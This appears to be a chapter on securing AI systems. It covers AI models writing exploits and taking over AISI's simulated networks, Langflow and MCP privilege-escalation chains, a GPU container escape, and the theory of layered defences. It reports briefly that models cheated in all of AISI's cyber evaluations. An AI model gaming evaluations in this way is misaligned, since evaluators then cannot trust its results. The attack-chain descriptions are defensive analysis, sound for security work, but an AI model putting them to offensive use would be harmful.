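The alert has to reach the owner by a route the intruder doesn't control. If it arrives only by email and the assistant can delete email, an intruder who controls the assistant can delete the alert. An administrator's session must not be able to shorten the wait.

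### The OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw's gateway had a rate limiter and normally prompted the owner to confirm new devices. In February 2026, Oasis Security reported that neither protection applied to connections from the same machine.

Browsers restrict ordinary requests from one site to another, but they let any page open a WebSocket to a program on the visitor's machine. The gateway didn't log wrong guesses that arrived this way. At hundreds of guesses a second, a page could try a short list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes.

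After a correct password guess, the page could register as a trusted device, and the gateway approved it without asking the owner. This gave the intruder an administrator's session, and the owner saw nothing. Detection time was effectively unlimited, so even a password that took a month to guess would not have satisfied Schwartau's inequality.

Version 2026.2.25 fixed the problem. The official advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces, lists three conditions for the attack: the gateway uses a password, the owner opens a malicious page, and the intruder guesses the password. The second is easy to meet because people often open unfamiliar pages. The other two ruled out attacks on owners who used a random token and, in practice, on those with a long, unusual password.

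Oasis Security says OpenClaw's team rated the flaw as high severity, but GitLab lists it as medium, at 4.7 out of 10. That score is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has some rights on the machine and that no confidential data is lost. Neither assumption fits the demonstration well, since the researchers started from an unrelated website and could read the gateway's settings and logs.

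A gateway that refuses connections from unexpected websites blocks this route completely. Limiting local guesses would also have made the attack much harder, because the guessing stops when the owner closes the page, and although people commonly stay on a page for 33 seconds, hardly anyone keeps an unfamiliar one open for 21 days.

### Which delays AI can shorten

An AI tool can't make a gateway accept more than five guesses in 15 minutes, but it might make those guesses better, for example by using the owner's public posts to put likely passwords first. It can also keep guessing for three weeks, so a rate limit protects an owner best when it comes with an alert.

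AI has more effect on delays that come from the work an intruder has to do, such as studying a program, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw). After a maker publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw. An owner who hasn't installed the fix is protected only for as long as it takes someone to write an exploit.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested a model that the company initially released only to selected organisations. They gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, and a harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both needed a setting that most well-secured machines turn off.

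The researchers say such work used to take a skilled person days or weeks per flaw. An owner who installs updates once a month can no longer count on that much time. The need for expertise also delayed intruders, but it may delay them less now. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

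They conclude that defences which make an attack tedious rather than impossible "may become considerably weaker" against intruders who use such models, while hard barriers remain important. One hard barrier they cite is a rule that memory can be writable or executable but not both, which stops an intruder from writing new code into memory and running it.

Their other example, KASLR, is less convincing. It places the kernel at a random location in memory, so an intruder who can change memory doesn't know where to make the change. This works only while the location stays secret, and the same report describes exploits in which the model used a second flaw to find it.

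The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an intruder could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. The successful kernel exploits started from an account on the machine. The researchers credit the kernel's layered defences with preventing the network exploits, so a combination of measures can still stop a model that defeats some of them individually.

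*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) followed in May with results from two academic benchmarks. In both, the model is told about a flaw that the maker has already fixed and must write an exploit for it.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs |
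| Limit | 300 turns | 2 hours |
| Security defences | On | Off |
| Mythos Preview | Ran its own code in 21 cases | 157 successes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | None | 15 successes |

A success rate of 157 out of 898 understates the model's ability, because some of the flaws can't lead to a working exploit. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60% to 70% could, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If 65% is right, the model succeeded with about 27% of the exploitable flaws. Neither benchmark tests whether the model can find a flaw by itself, or whether anyone would notice the attack.

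### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

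A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The models started with access to a small network that had no active defenders, and they were not penalised for setting off alerts.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes the network as a test of whether models can find their own route.

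| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

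The hardening helped against the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed completely against its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, although it had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison covered by The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Several conditions made the Zero Energy test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security reports that:

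- AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

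The test therefore measures *P* for this network, starting from inside, and leaves out *D* and *R*. A team that detected the attack and cut off the affected machines within five hours would have stopped even the fastest run. A model that had to avoid detection might also have worked more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with known flaws within hours rather than days, and to detect and respond to suspicious activity quickly.

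The safeguards AISI disabled may also only delay an intruder, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones and expects them to match the Astra models' skills during 2027.

A defence that depends on how much work an attack takes is likely to get weaker during the life of a camera that stays on a lamp post for ten years. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it tested were ahead of that trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

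### Doubts about the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. In its April report, Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because software makers had not yet fully fixed them. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie compare the published cases to a highlight reel. They argue that without the rate of false alarms, nobody can tell how much skilled human work the model still needs.

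Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks to examine the claims. It found a clear jump in writing exploits, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Organisations reported many more flaws after they got the model, but they had also begun spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

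In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success doesn't always show that the model carried out the attack the testers had in mind. But AISI also limits how much computing the models can use in many of its tests, so those results understate what an intruder with more money could do.

These doubts apply unevenly to embedded systems. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on software like their training material, such as Linux and the major browsers, and worst on older embedded systems. A laptop assistant runs on familiar software, while a camera may run on an older embedded system. But they warn that an intruder who knows such a device well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. The camera's owner may have less time than the laptop's owner in any case, because cameras often go years without updates and nobody reads their logs.

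## How privilege escalation gets through layered defences

An intruder who gets past a login often starts with too few rights to do much harm. A guessed password may open an account that can only read, and injected code may run in a process that can't reach the owner's files. Privilege escalation turns that start into control of the system. It takes three forms:

| Form | What the intruder gains | Example |
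|---|---|---|
| Vertical escalation | Higher rights on the same machine | An ordinary user becomes an administrator |
| Horizontal escalation | Another user's rights | One customer runs another customer's agent |
| Lateral movement | A position in another component | An intruder in the AI application gets into its database |

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, has had flaws that allow all three. Its users build agents and workflows, called flows, which often contain keys to other services. In one case of vertical escalation, IBM, which handles reports of Langflow's flaws, found that Langflow ran code from a flow without checking whether the user was an administrator. Anyone with an ordinary account and a flow could run code with all the access of the Langflow service. OpenClaw had a similar problem. Until version 2026.3.31, a paired device could run commands on the host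 without a further check, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41352* (2026).

Langflow allowed horizontal escalation because it ran any flow whose ID a logged-in user supplied, without checking who owned the flow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw an intruder use this flaw in June 2026, together with another that let people run code without logging in.

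On a server with a single owner, the code-execution flaw already gave the intruder everything. A hosting service can run each customer's code in a separate isolated area, so that running code in one area does not give access to the others. The ownership flaw could get around this isolation because the service itself would run the victim's flow with the victim's credentials. Version 1.9.2 fixed the ownership flaw.

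The intruder was looking for keys to AI models, cloud accounts and databases. Each key opens another component, so horizontal escalation can lead directly to lateral movement.

### Why one layer relies on another

Suppose an employee asks an AI application to look up a customer's order. Four checks stand between her and the data:

| Layer | What it checks | What has to be true for the check to work |
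|---|---|---|
| Login | Her token | Nobody else has the token |
| Application | Whether she may use the order tool | The login identified her correctly |
| MCP server | Whether the query has a permitted form | The application forwards only requests its users may make |
| Database | The MCP server's password | The MCP server sends only permitted queries |

The database receives a password and a query, but nothing to show which employee made the request, so it would run the same query for an intruder. A later layer often lacks the information to repeat an earlier check, and even when it has it, repeating the check takes time and extra code.

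Repairs can make this dependence worse. Before version 1.3.0, Langflow had an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that was for checking users' code but ran code sent by anyone. The repair put the endpoint behind the login (Help Net Security, *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)*, 2025), so only the login then stopped strangers from running code. Researchers at Horizon3.ai, who had found the flaw, noted that ordinary users could still exploit it to become superusers, who have full rights, though they could already do this in other ways.

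### Langflow's automatic login

For developers' convenience, Langflow could skip that login and let visitors in as the superuser without a password, and this setting was on by default. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach the server could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also let any website read the server's replies, so a page open in a user's browser might steal a token from a server that the intruder could not reach directly.

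IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (July 2026) describes how the two flaws in Langflow worked together. A stranger could get a token from the automatic login and use it to reach the code validation endpoint, which Langflow had put behind the login the year before. The endpoint still ran parts of the code it checked, which let the stranger run commands on the server.

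In August, another vulnerability appeared in Langflow, which can offer its flows as tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each project has a setting for how callers must prove their identity, and the default was no authentication. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, a function that listed the settings requiring a key omitted this default, and Langflow treated callers without a key as the superuser when a component called MCP Composer was on. IBM described the flaw as the result of an incomplete earlier fix.

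| Date | What a stranger could do | Version with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Run code through the code-checking endpoint | 1.3.0 |
| July 2026 | Get a superuser token, then run code through the same endpoint | 1.10.1 |
| August 2026 | Run flows as the superuser through MCP | 1.11.2 |
| October 2026 | Bypass the login again, and run code | 1.13.0 |

IBM announced the October flaws on the 28th. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's bulletin, which attributes one of the four flaws to an incomplete fix to the automatic login. Another let an unauthenticated attacker run code through the list of tools that Langflow offers over MCP.

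IBM's description leaves unclear whether an attacker needed the login flaw to exploit the code-execution flaw. IBM rated both 9.8 out of 10 and listed neither as requiring an account, but it had given the July chain the same rating even though that chain required a token from the automatic login. The Hacker News points out that the bulletin does not say whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, Trent (2026) interprets the flaws as a chain, matching the July attack, in which the intruder uses a superuser session to create a flow containing code.

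Owners therefore can't rely on turning off automatic login. The fix is to upgrade to version 1.13.0, which also turns automatic login off by default. IBM offers no workaround for servers that can't upgrade. Owners who have used automatic login should set a password for the existing account before upgrading, or they may lock themselves out. By 30 October, CISA had not listed either of the critical flaws as exploited, though it had listed six earlier Langflow flaws.

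### MCP servers and their databases

Researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, focusing on how each communicates with the service behind it. They reported flaws in three.

The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, had several layers of defence. It verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But it accepted the database's name as a separate input that none of these checks covered, and put it at the front of the query. The query checker examined only the first part of the resulting text. Someone with access to a connected client could therefore run their own commands on the database.

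| Server | What it failed to check | What an intruder could reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The database name and the later part of a query | Any command on the database | Apache issued a fix within five weeks |
| Apache Pinot | Who was connecting, and everything in a query after its first word | Any table, by reading it | StarTree, the maker, added an optional login within two weeks |
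| Alibaba RDS | Who was connecting | Table names and structures | Alibaba decided not to fix it |

Pinot required queries to start with SELECT, the command that normally reads data. Akamai says the flaw can allow a complete takeover of the database, but the effect it describes most clearly is a stranger reading any table. StarTree's login option reduces the danger, but the weak query check remains behind the login, much as Langflow's code endpoint did.

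Three flawed projects among about 300 do not establish Akamai's claim that the three servers are representative of a broader problem. The researchers also chose to look at official servers, which may have more careful developers than the rest. The cases do show that when the checks in the MCP server fail, an intruder can do whatever the server's database account can do, because the database accepts the server's password. This is true even of actions that no user was supposed to have the right to take.

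Akamai recommends that MCP servers require a login, check every input and have only the database rights they need. For the Doris flaw, a developer could compare the database name with a list of known names, which is simpler than trying to recognise all harmful text.

### A container that could control its host

AI services often run each customer's software in a container, which shares the host's kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs by running a highly privileged helper program on the host each time a container starts.

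In 2025 the security company Wiz found that this helper inherited settings from the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that whoever built the container could use these settings to make the helper load the builder's code, which then ran on the host with root rights, the highest on a Linux system. The helper was a confused deputy, because it used its own rights on behalf of a container that had no rights outside itself.

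On a shared GPU server, an attacker could rent one container and use the flaw to read or change other customers' models and data. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which confirms the cause, the attacker must first be able to run low-privileged code on the machine. A cloud service that accepts customers' containers gives every customer that ability. A firewall doesn't prevent the attack, because a developer may download a malicious container and start it inside the network.

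Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Owners who can't update can turn off the part of the helper that causes it. The year before, Wiz had found another flaw in the same toolkit that also gave a container control of the host. Wiz's researchers conclude that containers should not be the only barrier between customers and recommend adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who escapes from a container still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the other customers.

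### MCP's local commands

In April 2026, the security company OX Security claimed that MCP itself had a flaw of this kind. An AI application starts an MCP server on the same machine by running a command from its settings, so anyone who can change the settings can choose what the machine runs. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision rather than a coding error, and estimates that it exposes up to 200,000 servers.

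The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users supply the command for an MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the tool ran any command it was given, even if no MCP server started and the user got an error message. OX Security says it ran commands on six companies' live services and that its reports led to ten entries in the public catalogue of flaws.

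Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that this was "expected behavior". The company did not consider this a valid vulnerability, because changing the settings file requires the user's explicit permission. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers, and said developers are responsible for securing their own code.

Anthropic's answer fits the laptop assistant because the owner may already run any command on the laptop, so putting one in a settings file gives her no new right. The answer does not fit a website where strangers fill in the settings, because they have no right to run commands on the website's server. In that case, the application's developer has connected a form to a command line, and the user who gives permission does not own the machine.

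The developer can block that path by offering a list of approved MCP servers instead of accepting a command. OX Security objects that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover this, and wants the protection built into the protocol. A safer default in the official libraries would help developers who never considered the risk. But a library can't determine whether the owner or a stranger wrote the settings, so applications that accept settings from strangers would still need their own check. The figure of 200,000 servers is OX Security's own estimate, and it doesn't show how many of them let outsiders change the settings.

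### Whether layers multiply protection

The usual argument for layers is that an intruder has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a single cause that defeats every layer at once. For *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, and a shared cause with probability *c*, the chance that all of them fail is

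*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

With *c* = 0.05, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times the 0.1% for independent layers.

| Layers | No shared cause | 1% shared cause | 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

If three layers have a 5% chance of all failing from a shared cause, adding a fourth layer lowers the total chance of a breach by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing the chance of that shared failure to 1% lowers the total by four points. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody can measure how often a typical gateway or kernel will fail against an intruder who has not attacked it yet.

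The multiplication also assumes that the intruder has to get through all the layers without a single failure. Suppose each attempt at a layer has a 10% chance of success. An intruder who must start again after every failure needs 1,110 attempts on average to get through three layers: 1,000 at the first, 100 at the second and 10 at the third. One who keeps each position after gaining it needs only 30 on average, 10 per layer. A stolen superuser token that lasts a year lets the intruder keep a position for that long.

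Shared causes are common in AI systems, because the same few components support many of the checks:

| Shared cause | What fails with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | The login, the permissions and any logs the account can edit | Langflow's superuser |
| One kernel | The separation between all the containers and programs on the machine | A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary account root rights |
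| One signing key | Secure boot, and every later check that relies on it | The AMI test key |
| One gateway | The login, the rate limit and the rules on tool calls | LiteLLM's acceptance of made-up tokens |

Langflow's administrator account shows how one cause can undermine defences that look separate. A Langflow component was supposed to run Python code with access only to a short list of approved libraries, but Python automatically added its full set of built-in functions, which defeated the restriction. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that the automatic login let strangers exploit this flaw too. In July 2026 IBM (2026) also disclosed hard-coded credentials (login details written into the program) in versions up to 1.10.1, so an owner who had dealt with one problem could still have been exposed through another.

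Several layers can also fail together because of an attack below the software. If a physical attack on a trusted execution environment (TEE) extracts its attestation key, no later decision that relies on evidence signed with that key can be trusted.

### Whether a right can leak

A designer can analyse the access matrix to look for routes to a right before an intruder finds them. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara suggests why finding every route is hard, since someone who cannot access a file may still be able to change who can. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the general problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

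"Protection in Operating Systems" describes a system as an access matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command changes the matrix only if certain cells already contain the rights it requires. It can add or delete a right, and create or delete a subject or an object. A right *r* leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. The system is safe for *r* if no sequence of commands, starting from the present matrix, can leak it.

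Their theorem is that no procedure can decide correctly, for every such system, whether it is safe. The proof uses the matrix to imitate a computer:

1. Each cell of the computer's memory becomes a subject. Rights in the matrix record what the memory contains, which subject comes next and where the computer is working.
2. Each instruction becomes a command. For example, if *s*₂ comes after *s*₁ and the cell for *s*₁ holds "state A" and "symbol 0", the command deletes both, writes "symbol 1" there and puts "state B" in the cell for *s*₂.
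3. When the computer needs more memory, a command creates another subject.
4. A special right appears only if the program stops.

No procedure can always tell whether the special right can leak. Such a procedure could also tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The result applies to arbitrary sets of commands, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that safety is decidable if each command makes only one change. Commands can require that a right be present but not that it be absent, so deleting rights can't help cause a leak. An analyst can therefore check for a leak by adding one new subject and one new object, if the commands allow it, and then adding every right the commands permit until there are none left to add.

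This restriction rules out some ordinary operations that need two changes in one command, such as creating a file and making its creator the owner, or starting a helper agent and giving it a right.

Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has a fixed size. But a matrix of 10 subjects and 10 objects with three kinds of right has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, so a complete search could take far too long. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a more practical compromise, a system in which subjects can create others and pass on rights, but only under a few fixed rules. The time needed to decide who can get a right in this system grows in proportion to its size.

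The theorem rules out a tool that can check the safety of every system, but a designer may still be able to prove a particular system safe. The designer should therefore choose rules simple enough to analyse. One such rule lets holders remove permissions from a token but never add them, so no number of handovers can turn a read token into a payment token. The definition of a leak also includes rights that an owner gives away deliberately, so the analyst has to leave trusted people out of the model.

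A proof that access rules are safe does not show that the program enforces them correctly. Langflow's rules gave unauthenticated users no rights, but the program still gave them a session. Safety analysis also misses confused deputy attacks, in which a program is tricked into misusing a right it already has, because these attacks do not change the access matrix.

### Removing shared causes

Separate credentials limit what an intruder gains from any one of them. The company's MCP server could use one database account to read orders and another to change them, with each available only to the tool that needs it. An intruder who takes over the search tool could then read orders but not change them. The administrator's account should stay out of daily use, and a different account should control the logs. A maker can also sign firmware and models with different keys. Separation creates more credentials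 to store, renew and cancel, and it fails if one process can read them all.

Designers can also make the privileged parts smaller. NVIDIA's helper needed high privileges to set up the GPU, but it did not need settings from the container. A helper that starts with its own settings, performs one task and exits gives an intruder less to exploit. VECODI does the same on small chips by keeping the recognition software out of the Secure World. A small component can still have a flaw, but its developers are more likely to find it, and they can run the component in a virtual machine so that its failure doesn't expose the whole server.

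The third repair is a fresh check at each resource. In the order example, the database could check the employee's rights as well as the MCP server's. MCP forbids the server to pass on her original token, but the server can exchange it at the authorization server for a new one that names her and is valid only for the database. The database then permits only what both of them may do:

rights for this request = rights of the employee ∩ rights of the MCP server

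If an employee may read only orders from the northern region and the MCP server may read all orders, her request can reach only the northern ones. An intruder who controls the MCP server can misuse the tokens of employees connected at the time, but can't read orders from a region that none of those employees may access.

This check fails if the database accepts the server's own password when a request has no employee token, just as LiteLLM accepted an empty identity. The check also adds a lookup to each request, and someone has to maintain the employees' rights in the database. If the database and the application rely on the same authorization server, an intruder who takes over that server can pass both checks. For a few actions, such as deleting all the orders, the company can require approval from a second person whose account and device do not depend on that server.
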